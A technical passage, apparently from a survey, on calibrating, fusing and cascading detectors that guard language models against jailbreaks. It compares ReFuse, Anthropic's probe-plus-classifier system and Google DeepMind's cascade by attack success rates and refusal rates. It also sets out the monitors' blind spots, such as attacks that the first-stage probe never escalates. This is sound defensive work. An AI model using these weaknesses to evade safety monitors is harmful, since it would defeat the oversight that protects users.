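Platt scaling turns a detector's scores into probabilities. It replaces each logit z with az + c before applying the sigmoid, and the operator fits a and c on labelled examples held out from the detector's training. Suppose a detector gives a logit of 6, or a score of 0.998, to a group of requests, only 95% of which are harmful. With a = 0.5 and c = 0, the logit becomes 3 and the score becomes 0.95.

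Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score can't mean a lower risk. Suppose five equally large groups of requests, in order of rising score, are harmful 2%, 10%, 8%, 40% and 90% of the time. The second and third groups are out of order, so the method merges them and assigns both a probability of 9%. Isotonic regression can correct more complicated errors than Platt scaling, but it needs more examples, and it may merge the highest scores, which would prevent a strict threshold from separating them.

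Neither method improves a single detector, because both leave the order of the scores unchanged apart from ties. In fusion, the need for them depends on the rule:

- An OR rule with a separate threshold for each view doesn't need probabilities.
- A weighted mean of logits with a tuned weight doesn't need Platt scaling, because the weight and the threshold absorb any stretching or shifting of either scale. The same is true of logistic regression on logits.
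- An equal average of logits does need it. If one detector's logits are three times too large, that detector has three times the influence it should have.
- A weighted mean of sigmoid scores can benefit, because tuning λ can't undo overconfidence once the sigmoid has pushed the scores close to 0 or 1.

An operator also needs probabilities to set a threshold that weighs misses against false positives. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false positive, the best policy is to reject a request when its probability of being harmful exceeds 1 in 1,001. That probability has to be accurate for real traffic, but half of the requests used to train ReFuse's probes were harmful. If one request in 10,000 is harmful in real traffic, a score of 0.99 that was accurate on the training mixture corresponds to a probability of about 1%. Correcting for this subtracts the same amount from every logit, so it changes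 the probability that a given threshold represents but not the ranking of requests.

Training a combiner on labelled examples often makes its output better calibrated. In the hallucination study by Chauhan and colleagues, the best ensemble had a lower average calibration error than every individual score in 29 of 32 cases. But the average error can be low even when errors are large at extreme scores, which is where the threshold falls when a detector is allowed very few false positives.

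### Putting scores on a common scale

Normalizing the scores makes them comparable but does not turn them into probabilities. One way to normalize is to subtract the benign mean and divide by the benign standard deviation, as in the separation formula.

Another is min-max normalization, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Deepfake Detection System for the ADD Challenge Track 3.2*, applied to several detectors of synthetic speech before fusing them. Each score S becomes

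S′ = (S − min) / (max − min)

where min and max are the detector's lowest and highest scores. A single outlier can distort this scale. If a detector's logits run from −8 to 6, a logit of 6 becomes 1. If one further example has a logit of 20, the same logit of 6 becomes 0.5.

Ranking each score against benign requests, as with the maximum rule, avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues mention an equivalent conversion, to false positive rates, as an option when the true score distributions are unavailable or unreliable. The size of the benign sample limits this method. With 1,000 benign requests, the operator can't distinguish a score that one request in 1,000 reaches from one that only one in 100,000 reaches.

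With any of these methods, the operator should compute the constants once and keep them fixed. Otherwise a request's score depends on which other requests arrive in the same batch.

### How ReFuse chooses its settings

Hazimeh and colleagues search for the weight and the threshold together, using the validation split of the probes' training data:

1. They compute the fused score of every validation request for each prompt weight λ from 0.01 to 0.99, in steps of 0.01.
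2. For each λ, they try thresholds τ taken from the resulting scores. With about 205 requests, this gives up to about 20,000 pairs of λ and τ.
3. For each pair, they calculate the share of harmful requests it misses and the share of benign requests it rejects.
4. They discard a pair if another does at least as well on both errors and better on one. The remaining pairs form the Pareto frontier.
5. They rescale each error to run from 0 to 1 along the frontier, draw a straight line between its two ends, and choose the point farthest from that line, called the knee point.

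If several points are equally far from the line, the procedure picks the one closest to zero on both rescaled errors. It breaks any remaining ties by choosing the point with fewer misses, fewer false positives and a lower threshold.

The table illustrates this with an invented frontier for 100 harmful and 100 benign requests. The last column gives the distances if one harmful request scores so low that catching it requires rejecting 40 benign requests instead of 10.

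| λ | τ | Harmful missed | Benign rejected | Distance from the line | Distance with one harder request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.10 | 0 | 10 (or 40) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 0.20 | 1 | 4 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| 0.45 | 0.35 | 2 | 2 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| 0.58 | 0.50 | 5 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The procedure first selects λ = 0.45 and τ = 0.35. With the harder request, it selects λ = 0.62 and τ = 0.20, which doubles the false positives and reduces the response view's weight from 55% to 38%. The knee point moves because it minimises the sum of the two rescaled errors, and the ends of the frontier determine the scale. One miss therefore counts as much as 1.25 false positives in the first case and five in the second, though the operator chose neither ratio.

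ReFuse's validation split holds only about 102 benign requests, so one false positive changes the measured false positive rate by about one percentage point. ReFuse also used this split to select the probes by F1 score, which combines precision and recall, so their validation scores may be slightly better than their scores on new requests.

The harmful validation requests are also plainly worded, so they provide little information about the right weight. On Dream-7B, the prompt probe alone and the fused score both had an AUROC of 0.9998.

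However, Hazimeh and colleagues did not tune the settings on any of the attacks in their tests. They fixed one pair of settings for each model and used it for every attack and benign test set, so the test results are free of this kind of overfitting.

Those results also roughly indicate the settings for LLaDA-8B-Instruct. ReFuse stops nearly all PAIR prompts that only the prompt probe flags, and most DIJA prompts that only the response probe flags. A high score in either view is therefore usually enough for rejection, which suggests that τ is below both λ and 1 − λ. But DIJA succeeds slightly more often against ReFuse (8.57%) than against the OR rule (6.29%), so the response probe needs a somewhat higher score to cause a rejection by itself under ReFuse.

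Swapping detectors between LLaDA-8B-Instruct and LLaDA-1.5 also suggests that the selection is uncertain. On LLaDA-1.5, the detector developed for LLaDA-8B-Instruct let through 2.62% of attacks on average, while LLaDA-1.5's own detector let through 4.00%. The borrowed detector also refused fewer benign prompts on standard benchmarks (0.93% against 1.48%), but more on XSTest (17.78% against 15.56%). The difference could come from the probes as well as the settings, but the settings chosen for a model are evidently not always the best for it.

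The knee point also makes detectors hard to compare, because it gives each one a different operating point. Hazimeh and colleagues tried replacing the linear probes with a multilayer perceptron and a small transformer. At their own knee points, these networks reduced the average ASR from 3.31% to 1.63% and 1.38%, respectively, but they also refused more benign requests. When the researchers set the thresholds so that all three detectors had the same refusal rate on XSTest, the networks' average ASR rose to 2.84% and 3.01%, so most of the apparent improvement had come from stricter thresholds.

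An operator who wants to keep the knee point can repeat the selection on many random resamples of the validation data and see how much λ and τ vary. Adding disguised requests to the validation data, using attack methods that will not appear in the final test, would give the operator better evidence for choosing the weight.

### How Anthropic chooses its settings

For each candidate weight, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold to give a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, so that every combination refuses ordinary users equally often. They then choose the weight with the lowest attack success rate on the red-team exchanges. Because the classifiers can stop a response at any point, the threshold has to apply to each conversation's highest score. A threshold that 0.1% of individual tokens exceed would stop far more than 0.1% of conversations.

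This procedure sets the threshold at the false positive rate that matters in use, and nobody has to label the WildChat conversations. However, it counts every flag as a false positive. If one conversation in 2,000 contained a harmful request, a perfect detector would use half of the 0.1% allowance on correct refusals.

The main weakness is that the ensemble weight was chosen on the same exchanges used for testing, which biases the measured attack success. Choosing the weight on exchanges from some red-teamers and measuring attack success on exchanges from the rest would remove this bias. Splitting by red-teamer would also keep variations of one person's attack in the same part.

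The bias is probably small for the probe and the small classifier, because the exact weight matters little when two detectors are about equally good. Suppose both have a separation of 2.0, their correlation is 0.5, and all scores are normally distributed. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the fused score catches 21.7% of harmful inputs with equal weights and 21.3% with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. With equal weights, raising the false positive rate to 0.2% increases the catch rate to 28.5%. Getting the false positive rate wrong by a factor of two therefore affects the result far more than a moderate error in the weight.

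The flag rate on WildChat also doesn't carry over exactly to other traffic. Two of the Anthropic systems had thresholds set to flag 0.1% of WildChat. In their first week in production, the separate prompt and answer classifiers refused 0.073% of traffic, and the single exchange classifier refused 0.038%. A low overall rate can hide a much higher rate for some users, such as scientists. Setting separate limits for general conversations and for chemistry or biology questions would reveal this.

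### Other ways to choose a threshold

*AlignTree* (2025), which describes another jailbreak detector, selects its threshold with the F-beta score:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Recall is the true positive rate, and precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. A β above 1 makes recall count more than precision. The method worked well in the paper's own tests. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it selected a threshold of 0.59, and the best of the values tried was 0.6.

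Precision depends on how common harmful prompts are. A detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 2% has a precision of 98% if half of the prompts are harmful. If one in 10,000 is harmful, its precision is about 0.5%. An operator who chooses a threshold by F-beta on a balanced data set will therefore usually set it much too low for real traffic, unless the calculation reweights the two classes.

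*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* proposes a detector called SALO and calibrates its threshold on XSTest. This directly limits false positives caused by alarming words, but the false positive rate on XSTest is a poor guide to the rate on ordinary traffic, where harmless questions that sound dangerous are much rarer. On LLaDA-8B-Instruct, for example, ReFuse has a refusal rate of 15.56% on XSTest and an average of 0.74% on standard benchmarks.

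### How many benign examples a threshold needs

If a detector's true false positive rate is 0.1%, the chance of seeing no false positives in n independent benign examples is 0.999ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% at n = 2,995, so an operator who sees no false positives in about 3,000 examples can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. More generally, seeing no false positives in n examples gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n.

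For ReFuse's roughly 102 benign validation requests, the limit would be about 2.9% even with no false positives. In the benign tests on LLaDA-1.5, ReFuse rejected none of the mathematics and programming problems but 4.44% of the science questions. A validation set of that size is too small to predict either result.

A good detector can easily fail a test that permits no false positives. The table shows how many examples an operator needs to establish that the false positive rate is at most 0.1% when some false positives occur, and how often a detector with a true rate of 0.05% would pass.

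| False positives permitted | Benign examples needed | Chance of passing with a true rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 76% |

These limits apply only if the operator fixes the threshold before looking at the examples. If the operator tries 20,000 combinations and reports the best one's false positives on the same data, the limit is meaningless, so the final check needs a separate benign set.

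The flag rate for a threshold set from benign data also has a margin of error. If the threshold flags 10 of 10,000 benign conversations, the true rate is probably between 0.05% and 0.17%. If it flags 100 of 100,000, the true rate is probably between 0.08% and 0.12%. When many conversations are repeated or very similar, as can happen when a few heavy users dominate the data, the range is wider than it would be for the same number of independent conversations.

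### Sharing a false positive budget

With an OR rule, the operator has to divide the permitted false positives between the detectors. If A and B are the sets of benign requests that each detector flags, then

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The overlap P(A and B) is between zero and the smaller of the two rates. So if two detectors each flag 0.1% of benign requests, together they flag between 0.1% (if they always flag the same requests) and 0.2% (if they never do). Independent detectors would flag 0.1999%, almost the maximum, because two rare errors seldom coincide by chance.

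The operator can keep the total false positive rate within 0.1% without measuring the overlap by giving each detector a budget of 0.05%. If 40% of each detector's false positives are also flagged by the other, the combined rate is 1.6 times the individual rate, so each detector can have 0.0625%. The budgets need not be equal. An extra 0.01% should go to whichever detector would then catch more additional attacks that the other misses.

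A fused score avoids this division because it has only one threshold, and the operator can measure the false positive rate at that threshold directly. The budget then applies to the combined system, however much the views overlap.

### What happens when traffic or attacks change

A small change in benign traffic can greatly change the false positive rate at a strict threshold. If benign scores are normally distributed, a threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the mean flags 0.1% of them. If the mean then rises by 0.3 standard deviations, perhaps because more users ask medical questions, the same threshold flags 0.26%.

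Changing the model's configuration can have a similar effect on one view. Hazimeh and colleagues kept ReFuse's probes, weight and threshold fixed while varying the number of masks reserved for the answer. With 64 masks, DIJA succeeded 1.14% of the time against ReFuse, the same as against the response probe alone. With 512 masks, it succeeded 16.57% of the time against ReFuse and 12.00% against the response probe alone. The response scores had become less reliable, and the fixed weight raised DIJA's success rate further by giving too much influence to the prompt probe, which mostly misses DIJA. PAIR's success rate stayed at about 1% regardless of the number of masks, so a test with only PAIR prompts would not have revealed the problem.

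The speech study by Zhang and colleagues shows that fusion can help less on unfamiliar data. Its metric is the equal error rate, measured at the threshold where misses and false positives are equally common. On ASVspoof 2019, a standard benchmark of synthetic speech, two neural networks had equal error rates of 3.67% and 3.23%. Averaging their scores with equal weights reduced the rate to 2.56%, which is 21% below the better network's rate.

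The researchers then entered a competition with clean training recordings but test recordings that contained noise, background music and speech from new synthesis methods. They fitted the weights by logistic regression on a small labelled set from a related task. Fusing two networks in the first round reduced the equal error rate from 10.30% to 9.59%, and fusing six in the second reduced it from 14.11% to 13.11%, a relative improvement of only about 7% each time.

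The weights fit the new data poorly. In the second round, the network with the lowest equal error rate had a weight of −0.118, while one with a slightly higher rate had a weight of 0.823.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to overconfidence. On the competition recordings, different networks often gave the same recording extreme but opposite scores, and the fused detector did worse unless one network dominated. They also blame the low correlation between the networks' scores. This seems to contradict the separation formula, but they could measure the correlation only across real and fake recordings together, because the competition had not released its labels. Any two accurate detectors should be correlated across that mix, so a low correlation there probably means that the detectors have become inaccurate, rather than that they complement each other.

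The same competition shows how a change in the mix of attacks affects the performance of a fixed rule. Zhang and colleagues added a detector for recordings spliced together from real and fake speech. In the second round, this detector overrode the fused score whenever its estimated probability of splicing exceeded 77.5%. This reduced the equal error rate from 13.11% to 11.96%, probably because that round contained more spliced recordings. In the first round, adding the same detector raised the rate from 9.59% to 10.93%.

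Changing data sets within one field can have a milder effect. When Chauhan and colleagues moved their hallucination ensembles to a second data set from the same field, the AUROC did not fall in 13 of 28 cases. But AUROC measures only the ranking of answers, so a weight can transfer well while the old threshold produces a very different false positive rate.

### Monitoring and recalibration

An operator can detect changes in ordinary traffic by tracking the flag rate. At a rate of 0.1%, 100,000 requests a day should produce about 100 flags, and normal variation will keep most days between 80 and 120. A rise to 150 would warrant investigation. With 3,000 requests a day, the operator would expect only three flags and would need several weeks of data to notice the same 50% rise.

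The total flag rate can stay constant while the views' scores shift in opposite directions, so it helps to track each view's score distribution and how often only one view scores high. A sudden increase in requests with a high response score and a low prompt score could come from a new attack, a new kind of benign request or a software update. A reviewer can find out which by checking a sample of those requests.

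Missed attacks are much harder to monitor because they produce no flags. The operator can rerun a fixed set of known attacks after every change to the model or its configuration and list the results separately for each attack method. New methods require new red-teaming. Randomly sampling unflagged traffic finds few missed attacks. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a sample of 10,000 requests would contain only about one.

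If only the benign scores have changed, the operator can usually keep the weight and reset the threshold on recent benign traffic. If one view has become less accurate, or a new attack appears in only one view, the operator also needs to refit the weight on new labelled examples. If both views miss the new attack, changing the weight won't help much, and the operator needs to retrain the probes.

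Automatically adjusting the threshold to keep the flag rate constant would be dangerous. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests normally exceed the threshold, and a wave of attacks adds 400 more. Raising the threshold to restore the 0.1% flag rate would let about 400 of those 500 requests through. A person should therefore check whether the additional flags are false positives before raising the threshold.

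The operator can test new settings on live traffic without using them to refuse any requests, which is called shadow deployment. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 and measured a flag rate of 0.05%. Running the old and new settings on the same requests also shows which decisions would change, so reviewers can concentrate on those.

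## Reducing the cost of the second view

A second view takes almost no extra compute if it reuses hidden states the model has already computed. It can take as much compute as the model itself if another language model has to process the text. Developers have saved money by taking both scores from one pass, or by running the compute-heavy view only on cases that a lighter one selects. This second arrangement, called a cascade, has produced the largest savings, but it can miss attacks that only the compute-heavy view would detect.

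### What a second view costs

A language model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter to process a token. A monitor with 8 billion parameters therefore uses about 16 billion operations per token, which adds about 11% to the compute a 70-billion-parameter model needs to process the same text. Anthropic's first published classifiers added 23%. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a monitor about as capable as the model it guards could double the compute.

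A probe needs much less compute than a separate model. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would use about 377,000 operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters would use about 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many. The comparison assumes the probe reads the model that is already answering the user. A probe on any other model also needs that model's forward pass.

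ReFuse makes two passes before generation, but the pass with masks is also the first step of decoding, so only the prompt-only pass adds computation. With a 50-token prompt and 256 masks, the model processes 306 positions at each of 128 steps. The prompt-only pass adds 50 positions once, or about 0.1%. Even with a very long prompt, it adds less than 1/128, or 0.8%. It could add more in a model that decodes in fewer steps, up to 12.5% with eight steps.

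The prompt-only pass also slightly delays the start of the answer, and the operator may have to hold the answer back while a detector reads it.

### Taking both scores from one pass

Hazimeh and colleagues also tested ReFuse+, which drops the prompt-only pass and takes both scores from the pass with masks. It keeps ReFuse's response probe, which scores the average hidden state at response positions. Its prompt probe scores the average at prompt positions and is newly trained on states computed with the masks present. The table gives attack success rates and benign refusal rates on LLaDA-8B-Instruct.

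| Test | Prompt probe, no masks | Prompt probe, with masks | ReFuse | ReFuse+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PastTense | 8.57% | 25.71% | 3.43% | 3.43% |
| PAIR | 1.67% | 1.67% | 0.56% | 0.00% |
| ReNeLLM | 23.33% | 36.67% | 14.44% | 3.33% |
| DIJA | 63.43% | 85.71% | 8.57% | 26.86% |
| PAD | 1.67% | 3.89% | 1.11% | 2.22% |
| Average of all nine attack sets | 11.27% | 17.63% | 3.31% | 4.17% |
| Benign refusals, standard benchmarks | 0.37% | 0.37% | 0.74% | 4.63% |
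| Benign refusals, XSTest | 12.22% | 12.22% | 15.56% | 15.56% |

The prompt probe does worse when masks are present. In LLaDA, each prompt position also attends to the 256 masks after the prompt, which outnumber the tokens of a 50-token prompt by five to one. The prompt's hidden states then mix the user's words with the model's early computation of an answer. In a left-to-right model, adding masks after the prompt would leave those states unchanged.

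With this mixture, DIJA's success rate against the prompt probe rises from 63.43% to 85.71%, even though the response positions reveal most DIJA attempts. Evidently the prompt positions lose useful information without gaining what the response probe detects. Hazimeh and colleagues measured the effect of the masks but did not isolate its mechanism.

ReFuse+ does much better on ReNeLLM than ReFuse, even though its prompt probe does worse there, probably because it rejects prompts more readily. ReFuse+ refuses 11.11% of the ARC-C science questions, while its two probes, each at its own threshold, refuse only 1.11% and 0.56%. Most of the ReFuse+ refusals must therefore come from moderate scores that neither probe would flag alone. A combined threshold low enough to refuse these questions would also catch many ReNeLLM prompts.

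The selected weight probably also gives the prompt probe too much influence. On DIJA, the response probe alone lets only 6.29% of attempts succeed, so ReFuse+ loses at least another 20% by combining it with the weaker prompt probe.

The increase in average attack success from 3.31% to 4.17% therefore understates how much worse ReFuse+ performs, because it also refuses six times as many ordinary requests. Raising its threshold until it refused only 0.74% of those requests would let more attacks through. For a model with 128 decoding steps, a saving of less than 1% doesn't justify the worse performance.

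### Google DeepMind's two-threshold cascade

Savings are much larger when the second view is a separate language model. Kramár and colleagues built a cascade to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A probe reads the hidden states of one middle layer, scores every window of ten tokens, and takes the highest result. With p as the probe's score, the cascade follows this rule:

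- If p ≤ τ₁, accept the prompt.
- If τ₁ < p < τ₂, ask a language model and follow its verdict.
- If p ≥ τ₂, reject the prompt.

The language model in the middle is another copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to classify the prompt. Its yes-or-no answer replaces the probe's score, so this cascade chooses between two detectors rather than fusing their scores.

To choose τ₁ and τ₂, Kramár and colleagues first send every validation prompt to the language model. They then use the probe to classify more of the prompts, working inwards from the lowest and highest scores. At each step, they extend whichever end adds less error per call saved. The error can also fall, because the probe is sometimes right when the language model is wrong.

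The researchers measure error as a weighted average in which a false positive on ordinary prompts counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The probe alone had an error of 2.64% and Flash alone 2.04%. The best cascade had a lower error than Flash at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Most of the confidence intervals overlap, so the saving is much better established than the improvement in accuracy. The paper gives the share of prompts that the cascade sends to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

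Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every cost level, even though the comparison excluded the cost of Pro's reasoning tokens. With either model, error increased when more than the optimal share of prompts was sent to the second stage. Both the choice of second-stage model and the share of prompts it receives therefore need testing.

At its own threshold, the probe missed 2.41% of known jailbreaks, compared with 8.74% for Flash. But it missed 42.46% of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, compared with 20.65% for Flash. In the cascade, Flash can catch one of these stories only if the probe's score for it is above τ₁.

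### Routing by the probe's uncertainty

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used a cascade that fuses the scores. Their task was to detect conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice, so most of their test cases were not attacks. They trained the probe on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B and tested several other language models as the second stage.

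The probe scores every conversation, and the system ranks the conversations by score. It sends the k% ranked nearest the median to the second model and averages the two scores for each. All other conversations keep the probe's score. With k = 40, for example, the second model reads the conversations between the 30th and 70th percentiles.

McKenzie and colleagues used the median because the probe's probabilities were poorly calibrated, so 0.5 did not reliably mark the most uncertain cases. Running a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on only 40% of the conversations gave the same average AUROC as running it on all of them. The cascade typically matched the performance of the stronger second models with a half to a third of the compute.

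With most second models, the cascade could beat both the probe alone and the second model alone, even when the second model was a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model that performed worse than the probe. The exceptions were the strongest model, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, which the cascade could not improve on, and a prompted Gemma-3-1B, which made the probe's results much worse.

The researchers also tried sending the cases with the highest or lowest scores to the second model, and replacing the average with the maximum or with the second model's score alone. Sending cases with scores near the median and averaging worked most consistently. They still advise against selecting cases near the median in a deployed system, where the first stage would be meant to flag cases for further analysis.

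Their results at a low false positive rate also show why a probe often works better as a filter than as a final judge. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model. The probe detected many more at false positive rates of 20% to 40%. Those rates would be unacceptable for refusals but may be acceptable if each false positive only triggers another model call.

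### Anthropic's production system

Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two language models. The smaller model, about a third the size of the larger, read every exchange and sent about 10% to the larger one. If the larger model uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, 77% of it in the first stage. Reducing the second stage's compute could therefore save at most another 0.10 units.

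The production system replaces the first stage with a linear probe on the model being guarded, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe scores each exchange as the model writes. If its score exceeds an escalation threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The system refuses the exchange if the combined score is high enough. During a month of shadow deployment, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05%. The table compares its compute use and refusal rate with those of the earlier systems, with the separate prompt and answer classifiers set to 100.

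| System | Relative computing cost | Refusals in production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The production system uses about an eighth as much compute as the earlier cascade and a fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier. It flags 50 exchanges per 100,000, compared with 36 for the cascade and 38 for the single classifier. The systems ran on different traffic, which may explain part of the difference.

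The cascade accounts for only part of the 40-fold saving. Running the classifier on 5.5% of exchanges reduces its computation by a factor of 18. The remaining factor of a little over two comes from newer models and a more efficient way of running them. The researchers put that improvement at a factor of three, somewhat more than the figures in the table imply.

The table below follows one million exchanges at the rates Anthropic measured. The attack counts are invented, based on the assumption that 200 exchanges are attacks, the probe escalates 90% of them, and the combined score catches 95% of the escalated attacks.

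| Stage | Exchanges | Attacks among them |
|---|---|---|
| The probe scores the exchange | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| The system accepts it on the probe's score alone | 945,000 | 20 |
| The classifier reads it | 55,000 | 180 |
| The system accepts it after the second stage | 54,500 | 9 |
| The system refuses it | 500 | 171 |

More than 99% of the escalated exchanges are still allowed through. A probe that had to refuse exchanges by itself could flag only 500, but here it can select 55,000, so the operator can set a much lower threshold. The classifier then runs 55,000 times instead of a million.

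The system misses 29 attacks in this example, 20 of which never reach the classifier. A perfect classifier would raise the number caught from 171 to 180, but no second stage could catch the other 20.

### The ceiling on detection

If the first view escalates a share e of attacks and the second stage rejects a share c of those, this kind of cascade catches e × c of all attacks. Because c is at most 1, the cascade can't catch more than e. The 5.5% escalation rate in Anthropic's system is for all traffic. The rate for attacks, which sets the ceiling, should be much higher.

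The ceiling matters most for attacks that only the second view can detect. Suppose the probe produces a logit of −2 and the classifier would produce a logit of 8. Anthropic's weights would give a combined logit of 2.5, or a score of 0.92. But if the system runs the classifier only when the probe's logit exceeds −1, the classifier doesn't run and the system accepts the exchange.

The next table shows what happens when only half of the attacks are visible to the first view. It assumes normally distributed scores. The visible attacks average 3 standard deviations above benign exchanges, and the hidden ones have the same score distribution as benign exchanges.

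| Benign exchanges escalated | Ceiling for visible attacks | Ceiling for hidden attacks | Ceiling for all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 1% | 38% |
| 5.5% | 92% | 5.5% | 49% |
| 10% | 96% | 10% | 53% |
| 20% | 98% | 20% | 59% |

Escalating 20% of exchanges instead of 5.5% nearly quadruples calls to the second stage but raises the overall ceiling by only about ten percentage points. For hidden attacks, the first view does no better than choosing exchanges at random. Running both views on every exchange would avoid this limit.

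In ReFuse, running the response probe only on prompts that the prompt probe had flagged would amount to an AND rule, which lets most DIJA attempts through. Lowering the prompt probe's threshold for flagging would catch some of them, but the response score takes almost no extra compute in a diffusion model, so there is no reason not to run the response probe on every prompt.

An operator can sometimes skip the second view without changing any decision. For example, with a prompt weight of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.3, ReFuse can reject a request as soon as the prompt score reaches 0.5. But it can't safely accept any request early at these settings, because a high response score alone is enough for rejection. A weighted mean of logits never allows early acceptance unless the operator caps the logits, because they have no upper limit.

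The ceiling seems to be less of a problem for Anthropic's system than for one that reads only the prompt. Its probe reads the whole exchange, so it can still escalate a disguised request when the answer begins to reveal the harm. In an offline test on red-team exchanges, a similar cascade let fewer attacks through than the small classifier running alone and used one-hundredth of the compute, so the probe evidently escalated most of the attacks that mattered.

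Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold of their earlier cascade so that it flagged the vast majority of examples in internal red-teaming data. Attackers then found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, about the same rate as for the single exchange classifier. This suggests the cascade lost little protection, although the classifiers were also newer and the counts are small.

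The first view can escalate most known attacks and still miss many of those that only the second view would flag. An operator can measure this loss by running both views on a set of attacks, selecting those that only the second view flags, and counting how many the first view would not have escalated. The operator should do this separately for each attack method.

### Escalating high scores or uncertain ones

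Anthropic's cascade escalates every exchange that scores above one threshold, while Google DeepMind's rejects the highest-scoring exchanges without using the second view. Both accept everything below their lowest threshold, so both miss any harmful exchange that scores below it. McKenzie and colleagues' rule differs more, because it selects cases by rank rather than by how likely they are to be harmful.

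The table compares the three rules on the visible attacks from the example above. Attacks are rare, and each rule sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second view. Using the first view alone, the two-threshold rule rejects the top 0.01% of benign scores and the median rule rejects the top 0.05%.

| Cases sent to the second view | Attacks sent | Attacks rejected by the first view alone | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
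| All scores in the top 5.5% | 68% + 24% = 92% | 0% | 92% |
| The top 5.5%, except the highest 0.01% | 68% | 24% | 92% |
| The 5.5% nearest the median | 0.06% | 39% | 39% |

Sending exchanges that score near the median to the second view fails here because the median exchange in real traffic is almost certainly benign. McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets so that half of the conversations were high-stakes, which put the boundary between the classes near the median. If only one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the doubtful cases are near the top of the ranking.

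Rejecting the highest-scoring exchanges immediately also saves fewer calls in real traffic than in tests with many attacks, such as Google DeepMind's, where more than a third of the prompts were attacks. In one million mostly benign exchanges, the example's two-threshold rule saves only about 100 of 55,000 calls. It also refuses about 100 benign exchanges without a second opinion, which is a fifth of the false positives allowed at a rate of 0.05%.

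Immediate rejection prevents a mistaken second stage from overturning the first view's correct, high-scoring detections, which a very low second-stage logit could do under Anthropic's rule. The two-threshold rule is therefore safer if the probe's highest scores are almost always correct, but escalating those inputs is better if many turn out to be harmless technical questions.

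## Comparing a fused detector with its single-view baselines

On LLaDA-8B-Instruct, attacks succeed 3.31% of the time on average against ReFuse, 11.27% against its prompt probe alone and 11.58% against its response probe alone. A simple OR rule does almost as well as ReFuse, at 3.74%. The detectors refuse different numbers of harmless requests, so part of ReFuse's advantage over the prompt probe may come from refusing more requests. A fairer comparison would set every detector to the same false positive rate and test them all on the same prompts.

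### ReFuse against its baselines

Hazimeh and colleagues also tested three existing defences. DiffuGuard changes how a diffusion model fills in its masks, RPO adds a fixed defensive suffix to the prompt, and Self-Reminder surrounds the prompt with an instruction to answer responsibly. On LLaDA-8B-Instruct, the average attack success rates (ASRs) against these defences are 46.09%, 43.46% and 28.41%, respectively. The table gives the average ASR over the nine attack sets and the refusal rate on XSTest's harmless questions that look dangerous.

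| Defence | LLaDA-8B-Instruct | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.29% / 12.22% | 61.05% / 10.00% | 44.27% / 28.33% |
| Self-Reminder | 28.41% / 20.56% | 26.62% / 20.56% | 13.86% / 27.49% |
| Prompt probe | 11.27% / 12.22% | 12.34% / 10.56% | 20.33% / 28.33% |
| Response probe | 11.58% / 20.00% | 13.13% / 18.89% | 32.38% / 32.78% |
| OR rule | 3.74% / 20.00% | 4.17% / 19.44% | 15.57% / 32.78% |
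| ReFuse | 3.31% / 15.56% | 4.00% / 15.56% | 13.23% / 33.33% |

ReFuse has the lowest average ASR on all three models, but on LLaDA-8B-Instruct about three quarters of its gain over the prompt probe comes from one attack set, DIJA. On the other eight, the average ASR is 4.75% for the prompt probe and 2.65% for ReFuse.

Even on DIJA, ReFuse does slightly worse than the response probe alone. DIJA succeeds 8.57% of the time against ReFuse and 6.29% against the response probe, a difference of four prompts out of 175. The gap is similar on LLaDA-1.5, where the rates are 11.43% and 8.57%. The prompt probe gives many DIJA prompts a low score, which can pull the weighted mean below the threshold.

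On Dream-7B, fusion barely helps against ReNeLLM, which both probes miss. The attack succeeds 88.89% of the time against the prompt probe and 87.22% against ReFuse, a difference of three prompts out of 180. ReNeLLM accounts for almost three quarters of ReFuse's average attack success rate on this model.

Self-Reminder has nearly the same average as ReFuse on Dream-7B, but it fails on different attacks. It lowers ReNeLLM's success rate to 8.89%, but DIJA still succeeds 89.14% of the time against it, compared with 22.86% against ReFuse.

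### How much ReFuse improves on the OR rule

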